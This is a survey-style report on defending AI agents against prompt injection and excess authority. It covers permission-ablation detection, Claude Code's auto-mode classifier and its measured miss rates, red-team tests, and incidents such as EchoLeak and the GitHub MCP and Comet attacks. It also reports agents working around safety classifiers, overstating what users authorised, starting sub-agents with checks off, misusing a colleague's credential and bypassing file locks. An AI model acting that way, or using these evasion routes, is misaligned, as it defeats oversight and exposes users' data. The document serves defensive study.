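3. The agent starts again from the original project with one permission removed. It still sees the same instruction file. Aletheia repeats this step for each permission.
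4. If the software passes its tests with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Before drawing this conclusion, Aletheia also checks that the removal reduced the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file doesn't reduce access if the agent can still read the whole folder.

The researchers tested Aletheia on 314 files with planted attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the attacks and 3 of the harmless files, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. With only 85 harmless files, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average, far more than running a small text classifier. That may be acceptable for an instruction file that rarely changes, but it would be slow for every incoming email.

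Every file was tested on the same task, renaming one function without changing what it did. That task needs almost no extra permissions, so the attacks were easy to expose. A harmless file might ask for access that a software release needs but the rename doesn't. Aletheia also can't flag a file if the agent fails the task, so an unflagged file may still ask for unnecessary permissions. Because Aletheia removes permissions one at a time, it may classify each of two editing tools as unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

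Aletheia detects manipulation by judging the authority requested in a text instead of the wording. To use the same method on Agent C, a developer would need tests that define a successful audit without relying on the auditor's email. Otherwise, a thief could use the email to make sending the payroll file count as part of a successful audit.

### Training an agent to use less authority

An agent may use more authority than it needs even when nobody has manipulated it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to avoid this. Each action was scored from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task had an allowance for each kind. If a task allowed 0.2 for changing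 data and the agent's most intrusive action scored 0.7, the excess was 0.5. Using less than the allowance earned no credit.

The researchers trained the model on 1,500 simulated tasks. They rewarded it for finishing a task with enough evidence and penalised it for excess authority. They checked each action before it ran and checked its effects afterwards, and they also counted blocked attempts.

Across 2,896 runs on 500 new tasks, the share of runs finished without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this improvement came from finishing more tasks, but the share of finished runs with excess authority also fell, from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, the best attempt reached 97.6% and the other two reached about 86%.

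The restraint carried over only weakly to other tests. On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which a less powerful tool is always sufficient, the original model chose too powerful a tool in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. When explicitly instructed to limit their privileges, the original model did so in 41.2% of cases and the trained model in 37.9%. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on this benchmark, lowered the trained model's rate without that instruction to 38.1%.

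For Agent C, this kind of training might reduce s, the chance that a manipulative email succeeds. But if C still had access to payroll and outgoing mail, H would remain 20,000. Tu and Tu therefore recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes.

### Recording what an agent may do

A system can't use H to set a threshold if nobody knows what the agent can do. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a standard record for this. They adapt the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to record an agent's tools, data and authority. Part of a record for C might look like this:

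| Part of the record | Entry for Agent C |
|---|---|
| Tools | Reads the inbox and payroll; sends mail to any address |
| Data | Includes confidential salaries |
| Credentials | Full access to the user's mail and all payroll records |
| Human approval | Not required for outgoing mail |
| Memory | Keeps notes between sessions |
| Other agents | Can send requests to the payroll clerk's agent |
| Logs | Records tool calls but not the emails C reads |

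Software can compare two versions of such a record before an update goes live. If a new version of Agent B could send mail outside the company, the comparison would show this even if the agent's model and code stayed the same. Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. This shows that the program can find changes in a record, but not that the record describes the agent accurately.

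Their program also calculates a risk score. A second formula ranked the agents in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but put only 46% of them in the same risk category. The scores may therefore help a company decide which agents to review first, but they aren't precise enough to serve as H.

Accurate records can be hard to obtain. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses, using documentation and any available source code. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed 205 as present and 83 as absent, but couldn't tell for the other 112. More than half of the mechanisms confirmed as present were off by default. A record should therefore say whether a limit is on and what it covers. An entry such as "limits file locations: yes" would fit both Codex CLI and Claude Code, even though their results were opposite.

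Records can also become outdated without any change by the company. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after a customer has approved it. If C's calendar service added a way to email attachments, C would have more authority than its record showed.

### When the task needs what the sandbox removes

Without payroll access and outgoing mail, C's system can let most doubtful emails through, but C can't help with an audit. Restoring both permissions brings back the full 20,000 units of harm, unless a rule also lets C send mail only to the auditors' address on record.

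Exceptions made for one task can also outlast it. In Claude Code, approving a website for one command can let later commands use it too. A company could avoid this by running C's daily summaries in a session without payroll access and starting a separate session for the audit, though this would be less convenient.

Strong isolation can also make detection harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

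## Reports from deployed products

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do inside it. Companies that sell agents increasingly leave these decisions to software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described the defences in a widely used product, and Anthropic has also published error rates. Their reports draw on real work, which benchmarks only imitate, but each company chose what to measure and what to publish.

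### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, lets a language model decide on permission requests in the user's place. Before auto mode, users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could also switch off every check, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

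Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve to finish the task. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it thought was its own. It may follow a planted instruction, or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Anthropic tuned the action check in auto mode to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its staff's work. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a project on a remote server. But blocking a dangerous action prevents the harm whatever the reason for the action, so the check doesn't have to determine whether anybody manipulated the agent.

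Auto mode has two layers. The first is a probe that scans tool outputs, such as files and web pages, before the agent reads them. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and keep to the user's request. This resembles context-free screening, but a false alarm does little harm because the agent still receives the text.

The second layer checks what the agent is about to do. It sorts pending actions into three tiers:

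| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Allowed |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project | Allowed, since the user can review and undo the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services | A classifier decides |

Some users had written rules that allowed almost any program to run, for example by approving every Python command. Auto mode suspends these rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

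The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only a decision on whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage receives the same information but reasons about it before deciding.

Both stages use more than twenty rules about what to block, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working on, though a company can add its own servers and services. The classifier also has instructions for interpreting what the user authorised. For example, it should not treat "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion, or the question "can we fix this?"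 as an order.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

An agent may also delegate work to another agent, which then treats the first agent's instructions as its user's request. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the human asked for. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case that agent was misled by something it read. These checks address a problem like the one with Agent B's message to the payroll clerk.

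### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs because they might contain planted instructions aimed at the classifier. It also removes the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved something.

Later monitoring supports the second precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases inside the company in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the aim was always to finish the user's task.

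Anthropic also tested its classifier with different inputs on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the classifier less accurate. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This makes sense, because a classifier can tell from a command how much damage it might do, but not whether the user wanted it. The comparison is one of the few direct tests of what information an action classifier should receive, and it suggests that including the user's request helps while a longer transcript can hurt. Anthropic doesn't give the error rates of the rejected versions, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were.

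Suppose this classifier guarded Agent C. If C's user asked for a summary of the day's mail and C tried to send the payroll file to an outside address, the classifier would have good reason to block the call, even without having read the stranger's email. The decision would be harder if the user had told C to send the auditors whatever they need. The classifier would see the address in the call but not its source, so it couldn't tell whether the address came from the company's records or a thief's message. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in exchange for protection against injection.

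The protection is also incomplete, because a call's details can include words the agent copied from a stranger's text. Only the probe could help against a false summary from Agent A.

### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | Actions | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
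| Overeager actions missed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, synthetic | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In 100 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block an agent eight or nine times on average, while the full system would block it less than once. If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 calls were dangerously overeager, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be correct, compared with about 17% of the full system's. The remaining false alarms are tolerable mainly because the agent can usually retry and continue the task.

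The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In terms of the earlier formulas, the classifier estimated H, the possible harm, reasonably well but misjudged the chance that the user hadn't wanted the action. Jing and colleagues found that some judges handle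 authorisation almost perfectly when they have explicit records of it. But a coding session usually has only casual remarks, and Anthropic found no change to the prompt that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their 128 prompts asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered, and whether the environment was low-risk or high-risk. There was no attacker. For each prompt, the researchers specified in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

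The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the authorised set.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits in tier 2 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

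The last row follows from auto mode's design, since edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues illustrate the gap with a user who asks the agent to cancel a job for ticket 4812. The classifier could block a command that cancelled somebody else's job, but if the agent deleted that job from a file listing the cluster's jobs, auto mode allowed the edit unchecked. The agent often edited such files because the usual command was unavailable, and it wasn't trying to evade anything. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object, was meant to prevent this kind of gap.

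The gap doesn't explain the 64 unsafe actions that the classifier did examine and allow. Many of the tasks depended on facts about the environment, such as who owned a job, which the classifier couldn't look up because Anthropic removes tool outputs from its input. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how sweeping a command looked. It tended to flag commands that deleted many items and allow commands that deleted one wrong item, though differences between the kinds of task partly explain this pattern.

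The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher. In the high-risk environments, it and the tier system together allowed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% in the low-risk ones. But the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Under the threshold formula, decisions should be stricter when H is larger, but if a judge can't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones very well, stricter decisions also block many more safe actions. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Most of the improvement came from restarting services, where auto mode raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 59.4%.

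Ji and colleagues stress that these miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, whereas most requests in ordinary work are clearer. Their simulated systems also kept important records in files inside the project, which made the gap in tier 2 matter more than it would for many programmers. Another language model judged the actions, and a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. The results describe auto mode as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

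### Adding context that strangers can't write

Anthropic made some of those changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode. Apollo inserted harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions and checked which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. The classifier's input now includes whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also has explicit rules about which data may go where.

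Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks that it had never shown Anthropic. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes worked beyond the examples Anthropic was given. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocked, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions of every kind. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the added context from that of the added rules.

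In March, extra information had made the classifier worse. The difference may be where the information came from. Tool outputs can contain anything a stranger writes, while Claude Code can check for itself whether a repository is public. For Agent C, the equivalent would be giving the classifier the auditors' address from the company's records without showing it the email.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open how much information a monitor should receive. A monitor needs enough detail to decide well, but more text increases the risk of injection, raises costs and slows decisions, and very long inputs can make the model less accurate. Apollo also asks when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may interrupt work that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to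 stop it.

Anthropic's classifier is also now meant never to approve certain leaks, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If Agent C had such a rule for payroll data, a persuasive email would be less useful to a thief, but C's user would have to send the file to the real auditors by hand.

### How much of the protection comes from the model

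Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluation company. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each, and counted an attack as successful if it led to serious harm such as a data leak or a fraudulent payment. It compared three Claude models in Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which has a similar permission mode called Auto-review.

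| Agent | Attack success, permission checks off | Attack success, automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is mostly due to the models. With the checks off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which is two in 2,160 if each Claude model faced all 720. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so this test can't show how well it would protect a model that was easier to mislead. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review can reduce injection, because many attacks succeeded without review and it prevented more than two-thirds of them.

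Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems tested. Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests, and even if no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in about 4% of similar ones. The Decoder also reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, but again only with auto mode on.

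Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 separates the model from the input probes more clearly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models in 40 coding scenarios. It then made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. These results are for the models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
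|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes cut the attack success rate by about 70% for each model, so screening text was worthwhile even though the screening didn't depend on what the agent could do. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the rate by more than 90%. A persistent attacker needs only one success, so the number of scenarios breached matters more than the success rate against that kind of attacker. Opus 5 with probes was still breached in 4 of 40 scenarios, although real attackers rarely get 200 attempts without somebody noticing.

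An additional layer doesn't always help this much. In an earlier test of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

None of these tests isolates how much the action classifier helps against injection. The Gray Swan test covered only the probes, and the Trajectory Labs test had both layers on. Apollo did test the classifier, but by inserting harmful actions into recorded sessions, so there was no live agent to mislead. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

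### Auto mode compared with human approvers

Before auto mode, a person was supposed to catch dangerous commands. To measure how well people do this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

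The testers refused the dangerous commands in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of these. Sending everything auto mode allowed to the same testers would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have restored all the interruptions.

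The artificial setting probably affected the testers. They weren't working on their own code, so a disastrous command would not have harmed them, and people protecting their own company's data may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study compares auto mode with people clicking through a long series of requests, not with an expert reviewing one important action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

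The 89% also depends on the choice of commands, which were clearly dangerous. In the ambiguous cases of Ji and colleagues, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined. The study with the 89% result also doesn't report how many harmless requests either side refused, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Usage records suggest that many people barely review commands. Users now approve 97% of permission requests, though most requests are presumably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so for those users the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to review more carefully when asked about the direction of the work. That favours asking Agent C's user about rare, important actions, such as sending payroll to a new address,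 but not about routine calls.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

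This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even at the same level of risk.

### Chrome's critic and its limits on websites

Manipulating an agent in a web browser can cause wider harm, because the agent may be logged in to the user's bank, mail and workplace at the same time. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google protects the version of Gemini that can browse on a user's behalf.

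The main model reads web pages and plans each step, so a page can mislead it. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a summary of facts about the action, not the unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, the main model has to change its plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject actions.

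Google and Anthropic both withhold the stranger's text from the model that judges the action. AgentWatcher instead gives its judge the passages that most influenced the agent. This judge may notice an instruction that a judge without the text can't, but an attacker can also use those passages to address the judge.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. Browsers already separate sites by origin (roughly, the site's address), so a page on one site can't read a user's mail on another. An agent that moves between sites could carry data across this boundary. In Google's design, another component without access to web content decides which origins are relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can only read from origins in the first set, but it can read, click and type on those in the second. Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the second set.

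If Agent C worked in Chrome and its user wanted a summary of webmail, this design should keep C away from the payroll site, whatever instructions the email contained. If the user wanted help with the audit, both the payroll site and the auditors' site would be relevant, so the limit would no longer separate the data from the place where it could leak.

Ordinary software handles some of the remaining cases. An attacker could have the agent open a web address that contains private data, so Chrome only lets the model open addresses that are already publicly known. The agent must ask the user before it visits sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message. Some of these checks rely on models that can make mistakes.

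Google also screens the text with a classifier, which checks every page for injection while the main model is working and can stop actions based on a page it judges to be a deliberate attack. Parker describes the classifier as a valuable layer that can't catch everything.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents the critic, the limits on origins and the human approvals as the core of Chrome's design in August 2026. Companies can also apply their data-protection rules to the agent, so that it can't open or export anything the employee couldn't. Those rules would stop Agent A's user from reaching payroll through an agent, but not the theft through Agent C, whose user has legitimate access to payroll. Neither Google publication gives an error rate for any layer.

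### OpenAI's argument about lies

In its March 2026 account of ChatGPT's defences, OpenAI argues more directly against relying on filters that screen text. Many companies recommend placing such a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate malicious inputs from normal ones. OpenAI reports that these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, which use a plausible story instead of an obvious command. To recognise such an attack, the filter has to detect a lie or misinformation, often without the facts that would expose it.

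The payroll email is an example, since exposing a thief may require the company's records. The argument is weaker for attacks that leave traces in the text. Anthropic's probes stopped most of the successful attempts in the Gray Swan test. OpenAI doesn't publish detection rates that would show how common undetectable attacks are.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and a few will succeed. A sensible company trains its staff but also sets a maximum refund in the payment system, so that one deceived employee can't do much damage. OpenAI recommends building in the limits that a human in the agent's position should have.

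OpenAI's engineers looked for ways an attacker could combine a source, such as an untrusted web page, with a sink, such as ChatGPT's ability to follow a link. Most of the attacks they see are attempts to make ChatGPT send private information from a conversation to a third party. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its training. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to pass information from the conversation to a third party, for example by following a link. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

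Safe Url could flag salary figures in a web address even if the text behind the request looked innocent, so it doesn't have to decide whether a page is deceptive. It covers only some ways of sending data out. OpenAI applies it to searches and page visits in its research and browsing tools, while small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs have a sandbox that asks for the user's consent to unexpected communication. An agent like C that sent mail through a separate service would need a similar check there. OpenAI reports no rates for missed leaks or unnecessary confirmations.

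### Who checks the companies' results

Although OpenAI is the most sceptical of text screening, all three companies combine defences in the model or on its input with checks on actions:

| Product | Defences in the model or on its input | Checks on actions | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Resistance of the model; probe that adds warnings | Tiers and a two-stage classifier | Yes, for the probes and the classifier |
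| Chrome | Training on known attacks; page classifier | Critic, limits on origins, confirmations | None |
| ChatGPT | Safety training | Safe Url, confirmations, sandboxed applications | None |

Their agreement is informative because these companies have more experience of attacks on agents than anyone else. But a company can add a layer because it is cheap and might help, so including it doesn't show how much it contributes. The companies are also reporting on products they sell. Even the tests by Apollo and Trajectory Labs were arranged with Anthropic, which published the main figures. Willison, who had predicted that coding agents would suffer a security disaster in 2026, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's August results.

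Independent researchers have difficulty reporting on deployed products. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) points out that companies find overeager behaviour by monitoring private traffic, which independent researchers can't use. Researchers can invent scenarios instead, but capable models may recognise these as tests and behave differently.

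Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions that programmers had made public and cut each one off partway through. A language model then continued each session by playing the user and supplying the tools' results, so Lim and Neo could steer it towards a chosen temptation. Another model judged the continued sessions more realistic than unrelated real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for sessions invented from scratch.

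In one scenario, the agent's own credential failed while it was uploading code, and a colleague's credential was in a nearby file. The agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In another scenario, a file was locked against changes. After written project instructions forbade getting around such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued.

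These audits measured the agents' behaviour and didn't include a permission system. Researchers could run the agents' actions through one, which would give them realistic cases without access to a company's traffic. They would still have to choose the temptations themselves, so they wouldn't learn how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

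## Incident reports and manipulation that needs no tool

Security researchers test deployed agents by attacking them, then tell the company what they found and later publish the details. Some of these attacks do damage through what the agent writes or remembers, without making it call a tool.

### Five cases from 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. An outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending one crafted email. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected text and got around a safeguard that redacts links. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes it as a variant of a familiar attack in which the assistant puts private data into a link's web address. According to Infosecurity Magazine's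 *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that work with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agents reach GitHub through a tool server, a program that gives them tools. Anyone can post a bug report on a public project, and a planted report can lead the owner's agent to copy data from private projects into a public one. When Invariant Labs tried this on its own test projects, an agent using Claude 4 Opus published the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The tool server had worked as designed, so Invariant Labs argued that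 GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, and recommended narrower access and a limit of one project per session. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public projects for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would probably have missed the salary, which doesn't look like a token.

Perplexity's Comet is a browser whose agent can use any site the user is logged in to. In another demonstration, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent opened the user's Gmail, read a one-time login code and posted it publicly with the user's email address, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity released an incomplete fix within two days in July 2025. A later fix seemed to work until further tests showed that it didn't fully stop such attacks either. Chaikin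 and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but other researchers have found similar problems since. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported successful attacks on several AI browsers, including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that made them leak personal data.

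Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Claude's website. Manifold Security found that the extension doesn't check whether a person made the click. Another extension with access to that site can fake the click and start a task that reads the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. By default the user still has to approve the task, but it runs silently if the user has switched on "Act without asking". The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the missing check in the extension's code and mentioned no victims. Manifold proposed a one-line fix, which Anthropic had not released by 14 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts this among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about ten days that month.

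In the fifth case, the attackers were ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) found websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary is an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The attack uses the assistant's permission to save memories. These were real attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone acted on a biased recommendation. Copilot now filters known injection patterns and lets users inspect and delete its memories. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour.

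### Which defences would have stopped them

Nobody replayed these attacks against each kind of defence, so most of the answers below are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Case | Text filter | Check on the pending action | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No, it evaded Microsoft's classifier (reported) | Only if the check covers links in answers (inferred) | Yes, if Copilot couldn't use private files while reading outside mail (inferred) |
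| GitHub | Many detectors miss it (reported, without figures) | Yes, if the user reads the request to publish (inferred) | Yes, with one project per session (inferred) |
| Comet | Possibly, since the comment contained direct commands (inferred) | Yes, since a summary of a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail (inferred) | Yes, without access to Gmail (inferred) |
| Claude for Chrome | No, the attacker supplies no text (inferred) | Yes, if the user refuses the approval request (reported) | Yes, for any account the extension can't open (inferred) |
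| Planted recommendations | Possibly, since the requests use words such as "remember" (inferred) | Only if the check covers saving a memory (inferred) | Yes, with memory switched off (inferred) |

The last column looks best partly because removing access prevents any attack that needs it, but this also prevents legitimate work that needs the same access. Copilot is useful because it can combine an outside email with the company's files, and a programmer may need an agent to work on two projects at once. For Comet, the narrower permission would have interfered very little, because the user wanted only a summary.

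User approval is also weaker than the table suggests. Claude Desktop, the application used in the GitHub demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

In both the Claude for Chrome and summary-button cases, someone else's request appears to come from the user. A fake click in Claude for Chrome looks like a request to read Gmail, so a language model that compares each action with the user's request would probably approve it. The summary button sends the company's words as if the user had typed them. Most research on action checks ignores this problem. Researchers normally give the model the user's true request, whereas a deployed system first has to establish that the request came from the user. LayerX, another security company, called an earlier flaw in Claude for Chrome a confused-deputy problem,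 the term Hardy used for the compiler that overwrote the bills.

### When the harm is in the answer

EchoLeak didn't need a tool for sending email, because the link in Copilot's answer carried the data. Other attacks are meant only to change what the agent tells its user, not to steal anything.

Peer review is one example. Some researchers hide requests for a favourable review in their papers, for instance in white text on a white page, in case a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Most journals and conferences forbid reviewers to paste in a model's review, but *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) notes that reviewers use language models anyway.

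It isn't clear how well the hidden requests work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added a hidden request found in real papers to rejected conference papers, then had GPT-4o review them five times. The model still pointed out weaknesses. It gave high ratings, but it also did so without the hidden request, so the test doesn't show that the request raised them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions across different models, but in its own test they made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. A reviewer's choice of words may therefore change s, the chance that the manipulation succeeds.

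An assessment based only on tool calls would rate this attack as harmless, because the model reads a file and writes a review but doesn't send, pay for or delete anything. H would be zero, so the threshold for a flag would be C / (C + 0), or 1. The system would let the paper through even if it were almost certain that the authors had planted an instruction.

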